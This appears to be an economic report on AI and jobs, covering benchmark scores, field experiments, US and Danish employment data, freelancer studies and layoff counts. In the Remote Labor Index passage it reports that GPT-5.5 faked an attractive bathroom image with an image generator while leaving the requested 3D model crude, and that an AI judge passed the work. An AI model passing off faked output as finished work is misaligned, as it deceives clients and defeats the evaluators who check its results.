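Beginners gained most in several of these experiments, but the same gain could be good or bad for their jobs and pay.

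Suppose a beginner at a support desk earns $16 an hour and resolves 2 issues in that time, while a veteran earns $24 and resolves 3. Each issue costs the firm $8 in wages, whoever handles it. An AI assistant then raises the beginner's output by 30%, to 2.6 issues an hour, but doesn't change the veteran's. An issue handled by the beginner now costs $6.15.

The firm may respond by hiring people it would once have turned away. Or it may use the beginners' lower cost to hold down the veterans' pay. A veteran would have to accept $18.46 an hour, 23% less, to cost as little per issue as a beginner. If customers bring no more issues than before, the firm may instead hire fewer beginners, since it now needs 23% fewer of their hours for the same work. The same firm may do more than one of these.

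How the beginners gained also matters. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that some gains on simple tasks may come from *passive pasting*, in which people hand in the AI's output unchanged. A beginner who does this learns little, and the firm could have the AI do the work directly. If she has instead picked up the habits of better colleagues, she is more useful to employers even without the tool. Lower turnover at the software firm helped the agents who stayed, but a firm whose staff seldom leave also has fewer vacancies for school-leavers.

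The economics blog Conversable Economist, in a review of evidence collected by Eric Fruits and Kristian Stout, suggests that AI's boost to young workers may be one reason firms in fields exposed to AI now hire fewer of them. This is plausible, but none of the experiments could test it, because the researchers or the firm had already decided who had a job.

A later trial is more directly relevant to how many people a firm needs. In *The cybernetic teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. The company could respond by halving its teams or by developing twice as many ideas with the same staff.

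### Paid work done by AI alone

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measures how well AI does work tasks alone. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts compared the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.4 did so in 83%.

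Each GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the files needed to do it. The *Remote Labor Index* is harder because it uses whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animated adverts, floor plans, data analysis and video games. According to Epoch AI's page on the index, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which together took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that pass.

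*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best AI agent scored 2.5%. The July 2026 scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November scores are Anthropic's, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

| Date | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
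|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 9 November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| 9 November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Whether a client would use AI for such work depends on the cost of failures as well as the success rate. The average project was worth about $580, and in July the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. Suppose a client spends the full $150 on an AI attempt and hires a freelancer for $580 only if it fails. At a success rate of 15.8%, the expected cost is about $640, more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it is about $490. Trying AI first is cheaper when the success rate is above about 26%.

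But the client also has to check the work. If checking each attempt takes $100 worth of her time, the expected cost at 41.3% rises to about $590, and the freelancer is again slightly cheaper. In practice she would try AI only on the kinds of project it usually gets right, so AI would compare much better than it does in these averages.

Checking the work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the human judges on projects by older AI models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model the client had asked for was crude and unfinished. The AI judge would have had to open the 3D model in design software to notice.

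### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon*, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is another measure of what AI can do alone. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success changes with the time the tasks take people. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent usually finishes several times faster.

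The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The speed of improvement is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's published data, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people could more than double or halve the horizons themselves.

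An AI model with a 50% success rate can still be reliable on some tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and METR looked at its results on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer whose work consists of the first kind of task could already rely on it.

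Time horizons do not work well as a measure outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI model's success rate does not fall as projects take people longer. AI can finish some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, yet fail to write down the notes of a short piece of music. So a doubling in time horizons does not mean that AI can do twice as much of the work in a support centre or an architect's office.

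### Why a high score is different from doing a job

METR lists three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and computer security. Their instructions contain everything a newcomer needs, whereas experienced employees draw on years of conversations and knowledge of their organisation. A program can also mark the tasks automatically, while much paid work involves dealing with other people and has no clear test of success.

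AI agents appear to do worse on work inside AI companies than benchmarks would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon should complete nearly all tasks of that length if they resemble METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success. Those estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are shaky because the benchmark horizons are estimated from a general index of AI ability, but OpenAI's own data point in the same direction. The success rate of OpenAI's agents had doubled since March.

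The gap is widest where the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

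A score can also include credit for partly successful work that an employer would reject. In September 2026 the best agent on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, law and consulting, and Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models work that their colleagues at Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and marked it by the standards they apply to staff. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% in that study, *We tried to automate Epoch*. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee.

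If an AI-written report meets two-thirds of the requirements but gets the main calculation wrong, a colleague may need as long to find and correct the error as to write the report herself. This is one reason benchmark scores can rise quickly with little change in who does the work. That change may come suddenly, once the models' mistakes are rare enough that nobody needs to check everything.

### From output per task to employment

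Time saved on a task is also a smaller share of a whole job. If a programmer spends a third of her week on the kind of work in METR's second trial, an 18% saving on it frees 6% of her week. Her employer might use that time for meetings or for testing she used to skip. If AI saved programmers 18% of their time on all their work, each could produce 22% more, and the number of programmers the firm wanted would depend on how much more software its customers bought.

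Experiments that give workers AI cannot settle whether it replaces them or makes them more valuable. The number of people is fixed before the trial begins, so nobody gains or loses a job. The researchers or the firm set the pay, as METR did with its hourly rate, so pay does not respond to what workers can now produce. Customers seldom pay less when the work takes less time, and a trial that lasts an afternoon gives rival firms no time to adopt the tool. The tests of AI working alone have no employer, and the Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers have already completed and been paid for.

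The tests also don't count firms that exist only because AI made them cheap to start. Conversable Economist reports that AI seems to be producing many new companies, often with fewer employees than start-ups used to have. Depending on how many survive and grow, these companies could make up for some of the jobs lost elsewhere or take customers from firms that employ more people.

Researchers have mostly studied support agents, writers, consultants and programmers because AI seemed likely to help them, so the average gain in these studies can't be generalized to nurses, cooks or electricians. To measure AI's effect on jobs, a trial would have to give AI to some firms or towns and not to others, then track hiring, pay and prices for years, including at competing firms.

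The Remote Labor Index tests freelance work, so the freelance market gives an early look at the difference. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork published on 10 November 2026, found that clients were asking for different kinds of work and new combinations of skills as AI use grew. Projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. But these figures cover only projects that clients still posted, so they would miss a client who used AI to make her own advert and the freelancer she would otherwise have hired.

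## What employment records show so far

Evidence about jobs has to come from payrolls, household surveys and tax registers, because experiments fix the number of workers in advance. The American totals for November 2026 show no mass displacement. The unemployment rate was 4.0%, down 0.1 percentage points from October. But employers cut 6,000 jobs, although forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

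Unemployment fell because fewer people were in the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the monthly household survey found only 22,000 more people in work than in October and 178,000 fewer in the labour force, so about 200,000 fewer people were unemployed.

Because immigration has fallen and the population is ageing, the economy needs to add fewer jobs each month to keep unemployment steady. Economists call this number the *breakeven* rate. Lichtenberg cites estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that it fell from a peak of about 250,000 in 2023 to about −3,000 in the last five months of 2025. Other forecasters put it between 20,000 and 50,000 in 2026. A month without job growth would once have been alarming, but it is now weak evidence of economic trouble, whether from AI or anything else.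 Figures for single months are also unreliable. In *The Employment Situation*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first estimated that employers added 165,000 jobs in October, then later cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000.

The unemployment rate is low, but people looking for work are struggling to find it. About 1.9 million Americans, or 28% of the unemployed, have been unemployed for 27 weeks or more. Laura Ullrich of the job site Indeed calls that the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Few employers are laying people off, but few are hiring either. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation, which would make firms cautious even without AI.

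Whether real wages are falling depends on what counts as pay. Average hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year while prices rose by about 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less than a year earlier. But hourly compensation, which includes benefits, was 4.5% higher in the third quarter than a year before, and 1.0% higher after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

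The US labour share is at a record low by two common measures. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The labour share of nonfarm business output was 53.0%, the lowest since that series began in 1947.

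Most of this decline happened before generative AI existed. The business measure was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, as Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but we can't tell from the share alone or from productivity. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947.

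### Young workers in exposed occupations

National employment can hold steady while it falls for a small group of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues look for such groups in the records of ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Their sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. Because the set of firms is fixed, new ADP clients are not mistaken for new hiring.

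They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Their main measure uses ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 of how far a language model could take on each task in O*NET's lists. Another measure uses Anthropic's data on the tasks people use its model Claude for.

Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, compared with about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. That is a mild slowdown at most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread displacement, though young workers are an exception.

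| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | About +10% |

If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would now be at 110% of its 2022 level. It is at 89%, which is 19% below that. By the same calculation, the gap has grown from 15% in July 2025.

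The missing jobs among 22- to 25-year-olds amount to only about 1% of all jobs in the sample, because they are less than a tenth of the sample and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Growth in less exposed work made up for most of the loss, but total employment in this age group still fell by about 2%, while employment in every older group grew.

The gap opened because hiring of young people fell further in exposed occupations. Since 2022, fewer workers of every age have been leaving or losing their jobs, and among young people that decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A support desk with 20 agents might lose five a year to ordinary turnover and replace only three, and this reduction would not appear in layoff counts. The drop in hiring affects school-leavers and graduates, and people who start work in a bad year can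 earn less for years afterwards.

Employment growth also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic's index uses Claude to sort conversations into those that hand over a task, such as writing an email to a customer, and those that help a person do it, such as commenting on a draft. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of use that hands over tasks. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and under 1 point above 40. Use that helps people do tasks was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40 and no clear difference for young workers.

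This is what one would expect if AI replaced beginners and made experienced workers more valuable. It is the study's most telling result, because there is no obvious reason why an economic slowdown would do more damage in occupations where people hand tasks to Claude than in those where they ask it for help. But Claude's users may not be typical of their occupations, and the division between the two groups depends on Claude's own classification of how people use it.

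Base pay has changed little. Pay for new hires aged 22 to 25 shows no clear relation to exposure to AI, and among people who stayed with the same firm, pay rose only slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer people while keeping salaries about the same. But the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed occupations.

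### How much of the gap AI caused

Education is the biggest complication. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, growth in young people's employment was 18 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrinks to 9 points. In an alternative sample of firms, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

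Which figure is better depends on why graduates are doing worse. If the pandemic disrupted their schooling, or if graduate jobs are scarce for some other reason unrelated to AI, the larger figure includes effects that AI didn't cause. But universities teach mostly codified knowledge, which AI already has. If that is why firms want fewer graduates, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't fully separate these explanations, because graduates hold no more than 35% of jobs in any occupation in the least exposed group.

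Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had also been diverging before ChatGPT. Jobs that people could do from home boomed in the pandemic, and many of them are exposed to AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 came after the gap had returned to its 2018–2019 level in late 2022, so the end of the boom does not explain them.

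Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job adverts in exposed occupations began falling that year, before the release, and Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that the deterioration began before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, the 18-point difference is almost unchanged after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept growing after rates had peaked. This test is weaker than it looks because the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how expensive credit affected software firms and consultancies.

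A general hiring freeze could also produce a gap on its own. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis stress that young people depend on new openings more than anyone else. Most people enter occupations that require a degree at 22 or later, so nearly all workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations are recent hires. People can start warehouse work at 18, so many 22-year-olds there were hired years earlier and keep their jobs when the firm stops hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

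ADP's clients may not be typical employers. They are larger than the average firm, and exposed occupations are over-represented among their staff. The American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2 points more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, compared with a gap of 13 points in ADP's records. The survey's margin of error includes no difference between the two groups.

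The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it counts immigrants when it weights the survey. The 19% figure is therefore better evidence about large private firms, particularly those doing office work, than about the whole country.

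In a review of this research, Brookings, a Washington think tank, called claims that AI is harming particular groups of workers "premature". It noted that measures of exposure are inconsistent with one another, and that exposed occupations differ from others in remote work, pandemic over-hiring and reliance on immigrants. It also distrusted employers' explanations for cutting staff. The review discusses the first version of the payroll study, from August 2025, so it does not cover the later widening.

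Brookings also cites Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who found that unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations. That is reassuring about people who already had such jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about beginners, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job and so can't assign an occupation to graduates who have never been hired.

Payroll records give strong evidence that young people have lost ground in office work exposed to AI. AI is the best single explanation for why the losses are largest where people hand tasks over to it, but the education results suggest it may have caused half the gap or less.

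### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

If AI is behind the missing jobs, one might expect them to be missing from the firms that use it. ADP hides the names of its clients, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check this. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could, because Statistics Denmark let them link a survey to the government's monthly records of every employee's pay, hours and occupation. In late 2024, about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the survey's questions about AI chatbots. They worked in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support, software development, accounting, law, journalism and teaching.

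Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In 2024, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users. The same group had already earned about 9% more before the release, so the 2024 gap is not evidence that chatbots raised their pay.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by no more than 2% in either direction. The same was true for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by no more than 2% compared with workplaces that did not.

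The share of early-career workers fell in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, including software, customer support, law and marketing, but it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots. The fall was at most a third of a percentage point larger at workplaces that did. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption could explain a national fall of at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so adoption leaves more than three-quarters of it unexplained.

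Work itself had changed a good deal. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 28% did so daily. Where employers did none of this, the figures were 41% and 7%. At workplaces with such initiatives, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots. About a third of these tasks involved checking AI's work or making sure people used it properly, and another quarter involved fitting it into the organisation's way of working. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot also had new work, such as spotting homework that pupils had generated with one.

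These new tasks may explain part of the stability. Of the users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other work. Humlum and Vestergaard think employers absorbed AI by rearranging jobs, much as firms spent years reorganising around earlier technologies before the gains appeared in the statistics. If so, the stability could end once employers finish rearranging jobs.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, and they tended to move into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful. This could be an early sign that AI helps people enter occupations they previously lacked the expertise for. It could equally be that people use chatbots more after starting an unfamiliar job because they have more questions. The survey also sampled people by their 2024 occupation,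 so it is better at detecting moves into these 11 occupations than moves out of them by people AI had displaced.

The Danish records end in December 2024. Three months later, the longest time horizon METR had measured for an AI model was about an hour, and the AI agents that now complete tasks of a day or more did not exist. The study is good evidence about the effects of chatbots that answer questions, but little evidence about software that can do a job from beginning to end.

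Even with newer data, comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can miss job losses that affect both groups. If every employer in a country, expecting AI to improve, hired 8 entry-level support workers this year instead of 10, adopters and non-adopters would look alike even though AI had caused the drop in hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard think large effects of this kind are unlikely, partly because 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. But they surveyed only people with jobs, which leaves out the people most likely to have been hurt by a cut in hiring.

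Studies comparing firms elsewhere have reached mixed conclusions. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms that had adopted generative AI were hiring fewer people into junior roles. They identified these firms by job adverts asking for AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such adverts reliably show who uses chatbots. Researchers using California unemployment insurance claims found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

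Bouke Klein Teeselink's *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025) found that British firms whose staff were most exposed to AI cut employment by about 4.5% compared with other firms, and junior jobs by somewhat more. The study compared firms by exposure, not by whether they had adopted AI. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed managers in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia, and found that most used AI but few thought it had affected how many people they employed.

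All of these methods can mislead because firms choose whether to adopt AI, and growing firms may choose differently from struggling ones. In Denmark, younger, more productive firms were more likely to encourage chatbot use. If successful firms adopt AI first, their growth can hide the jobs it has replaced. If firms adopt it to cut costs in a bad year, AI appears to have caused layoffs that would have happened anyway.

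### Freelancers, translators and support agents

Payroll records omit freelancers, who may have been among the first to lose work. A client can stop hiring a freelance copywriter by not posting the next project, without having to lay anyone off, reorganise a department or wait for someone to retire.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on a large online marketplace after ChatGPT's release. In the occupations it affected most, such as writing and editing, freelancers won about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than those in other occupations. Experienced freelancers with good ratings were no safer than the rest, whereas experience seems to protect workers in payroll data. Experienced employees may be safer because they know their colleagues and their firm, which a freelancer hired for one article has no chance to do.

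*Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff et al., 2025) found that demand for freelance skills that ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell between 20% and 50% below its expected path, most steeply for projects of one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled. These changes are much larger than those in freelancers' earnings, partly because this study picks out the hardest-hit skills while the earnings study averages over whole occupations, and partly because a writer who loses one kind of project can bid for another. Both studies cover the early years of ChatGPT, when it could do far less than current models.

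Translators have the longest experience of competing with AI, since free machine translation was widely available years before ChatGPT. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local areas between 2010 and 2023. Translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more, and they estimate that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translating jobs. The occupation was still growing, so the estimated loss consists of jobs that were never created. The data also don't cover fees, and a translator who now corrects machine drafts at a lower rate per word still counts as employed.

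In customer support, the evidence points to fewer openings for beginners in the United States and to no difference in Denmark between workplaces that adopted AI and those that didn't. Neither country's records include the agents in Manila or Bangalore who answer calls for American and European companies. A company that uses AI to handle simple questions may end a contract abroad before it cuts its own staff, so domestic payrolls could understate the effect on this occupation. This is also a reason not to judge the effect on poorer countries by American figures. An agent in the Philippines has less unemployment insurance to fall back on, and a larger share of the country's office jobs may depend on work that foreign clients can withdraw.

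### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once the comparisons are side by side.

| Evidence | Who is compared | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22–25, more against less exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% gap |
| American Community Survey | US workers aged 22–25, most against least exposed fifth | 2024 | 2-point gap, possibly none |
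| Humlum and Vestergaard, workers | Danish chatbot users against non-users, all ages | December 2024 | No change in earnings above 2% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, workplaces | Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots against others | December 2024 | Early-career share changed by a third of a point at most |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Freelance projects by skill | Soon after ChatGPT | Demand for replaceable skills down 20–50% |

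Stable earnings among Danish AI users of all ages are compatible with a shortage of jobs for young Americans, because the Danish figures cover people who had jobs, while the American gap consists mostly of people whom firms did not hire. Even in the American data, workers over 30 in occupations exposed to AI have done about as well as anyone else.

Timing only partly explains why the American and Danish findings differ. AI has improved greatly since 2024, and the American gap grew between 2025 and 2026. But ADP's records already showed a 13-point gap in 2024, when the Danish study found no difference between adopters and other workplaces.

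The American and Danish studies asked different questions. American researchers found that occupations exposed to AI hired fewer beginners, while Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish firms using AI did not cut back more than other firms. Differences between the countries don't explain the conflicting results, because hiring and firing is about as easy in Denmark as in the United States, and young Danish workers also lost ground in similar occupations.

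Both results would follow if something other than AI caused most of the decline by 2024, or if firms held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had started using it. Employer surveys might distinguish these explanations, but employers have reasons to talk up AI. A better test would repeat the Danish comparison with 2026 data. By now, firms that adopt AI should be using agents that complete whole tasks, and those that replace beginners with them should look different from those that don't.

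### What general displacement would look like

Wider displacement should be clearly visible in the unemployment rate. If the most exposed occupations employ 40% of American workers, and employment in them fell 19% short at every age instead of only among the young, the economy would lose 7.6% of all jobs. If half the people affected were still looking for work, unemployment would rise by almost 4 percentage points, to nearly 8%.

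The unemployment rate could miss some displaced workers, because people who give up looking for work leave the labour force. Labour force participation has already slipped to 61.8%, but ageing lowers that figure every year. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work would be a better guide, since few people of that age are students or retired. A lasting fall in that share, without a recession or a jump in interest rates to explain it, would be serious evidence of general displacement.

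Three other changes would point the same way. Firms would start laying off experienced staff in exposed occupations as well as hiring fewer beginners. Firms that adopt AI would shrink without their competitors growing by as much. Pay would fall in work that AI cannot do, such as cleaning and warehouse jobs, as former office workers applied for it. The last matters most for poverty, because it would mean moving to another occupation no longer protected people's incomes.

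So far there are only hints that the employment gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI has spread beyond the youngest workers. In the sample that Brynjolfsson and colleagues have tracked since 2021, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds grew about 7 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the firms they have tracked since 2018, the gap was about 5 points and could be due to chance. In occupations with few graduates, the gap already extends to workers up to age 30. The researchers now update their main payroll figures every month, and a decline among workers in their thirties would probably appear there well before it affected the national unemployment rate.

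## What companies, workers and forecasters say

Payroll records rarely show why a change happened and don't cover the future, so we depend on what people say for reasons and predictions. Most people who speak about AI and jobs gain something from being believed, so their interests matter as well as their arguments.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Most news stories about AI layoffs rely on a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies pay to help dismissed staff find new work. The firm adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total at 75,321 for November, up 71% from October, and 692,510 for the first eleven months of the year, down 41% from the same period in 2025.

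Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of November's job cuts and 142,393, or 21%, of the year's, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The year's AI-linked cuts make up two-thirds of all those Challenger has recorded since 2023. The table adds figures for May from CME Group (2026) and for the previous November from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

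| Month | Announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly figure depends heavily on when a few large companies announce cuts, so its 97% fall between May and October does not mean AI became that much less able to replace people. In November the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. Consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. That plan probably explains much of November's rise.

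CME Group warns that the count does not separate layoffs due soon from those planned for later. If a company plans to cut 15,000 jobs by the end of 2030, it will cut about 300 a month, but the count includes all 15,000 in the month of the announcement.

The spread to new industries may matter more than the total. For most of the year, the companies blaming AI were in technology. In November, insurers announced 5,711 job cuts, their highest monthly figure on record and slightly more than the 5,459 in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate, a large insurer, named AI as a factor.

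These numbers are all small compared with ordinary turnover. US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of employees, and hired 5.4 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026). If all the cuts that employers blamed on AI in November had taken effect at once, they would have made up about 1.3% of a normal month's layoffs. The year's average of about 13,000 such cuts a month would have made up less than 1%.

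Layoff announcements are a poor measure of displacement because they also omit jobs that disappear when employers don't fill them. Employment has weakened among young workers in exposed occupations mostly for this reason. If AI led American employers to hire just 1% fewer people, 54,000 fewer would start a job each month, about four times the average number of announced AI cuts.

Job openings do not show a retreat from office work either. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both fields that look vulnerable to AI. But the hiring rate across the economy stayed the same, and one month of openings is weak evidence of a trend.

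### Why employers name AI

In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, the management scholar Peter Cappelli says of AI layoffs, "It's the kind of thing investors want to hear." Blaming layoffs on AI makes a company appear to be ahead of its rivals, while blaming weak sales would mean admitting to a problem. Executives who have spent heavily on AI are also under pressure to show results.

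Some companies cut staff in one product area to pay for AI in another. These workers lose their jobs because of AI spending, but this isn't displacement, because no machine is doing their work. An employer may still give AI as the reason, and the cuts are then counted in the same category as layoffs of support agents replaced by chatbots.

Employers may also avoid blaming layoffs on AI. A firm that wants its remaining staff to help improve the software might prefer to call the layoffs a restructuring. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so we can't assume that the true number of AI layoffs is lower than the announced one. The reasons for layoffs can also overlap, since a firm with falling sales may use AI to manage with fewer people. "Market and economic conditions" was the most common explanation in November, with 25,107 cuts.

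In January 2026 the forecasting company Oxford Economics doubted that firms were replacing many workers with AI. Its paper *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) noted that employers blamed other causes for job cuts far more often. That argument soon weakened, because by May AI was the reason employers gave most often. The paper's other argument does not depend on what employers claim. If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and in general it wasn't. US output per hour is still growing at about its long-run average rate, though Oxford Economics accepts that this could change fast.

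### What managers and workers expect

Anonymous surveys avoid some of these problems, because investors don't see individual companies' answers. In Yotzov and colleagues' four-country survey, few executives had seen AI affect employment so far, but on average the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees in a separate survey expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

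If the executives are right and their figure applies to the whole US economy, AI will remove about 1.1 million of some 160 million payroll jobs in three years, or about 31,000 a month. That is more than twice the monthly average of announced AI cuts, as one would expect if firms cut jobs mostly by not hiring. But the executives answered before today's best AI agents existed, and few are likely to have planned for software that finishes a day's work unaided.

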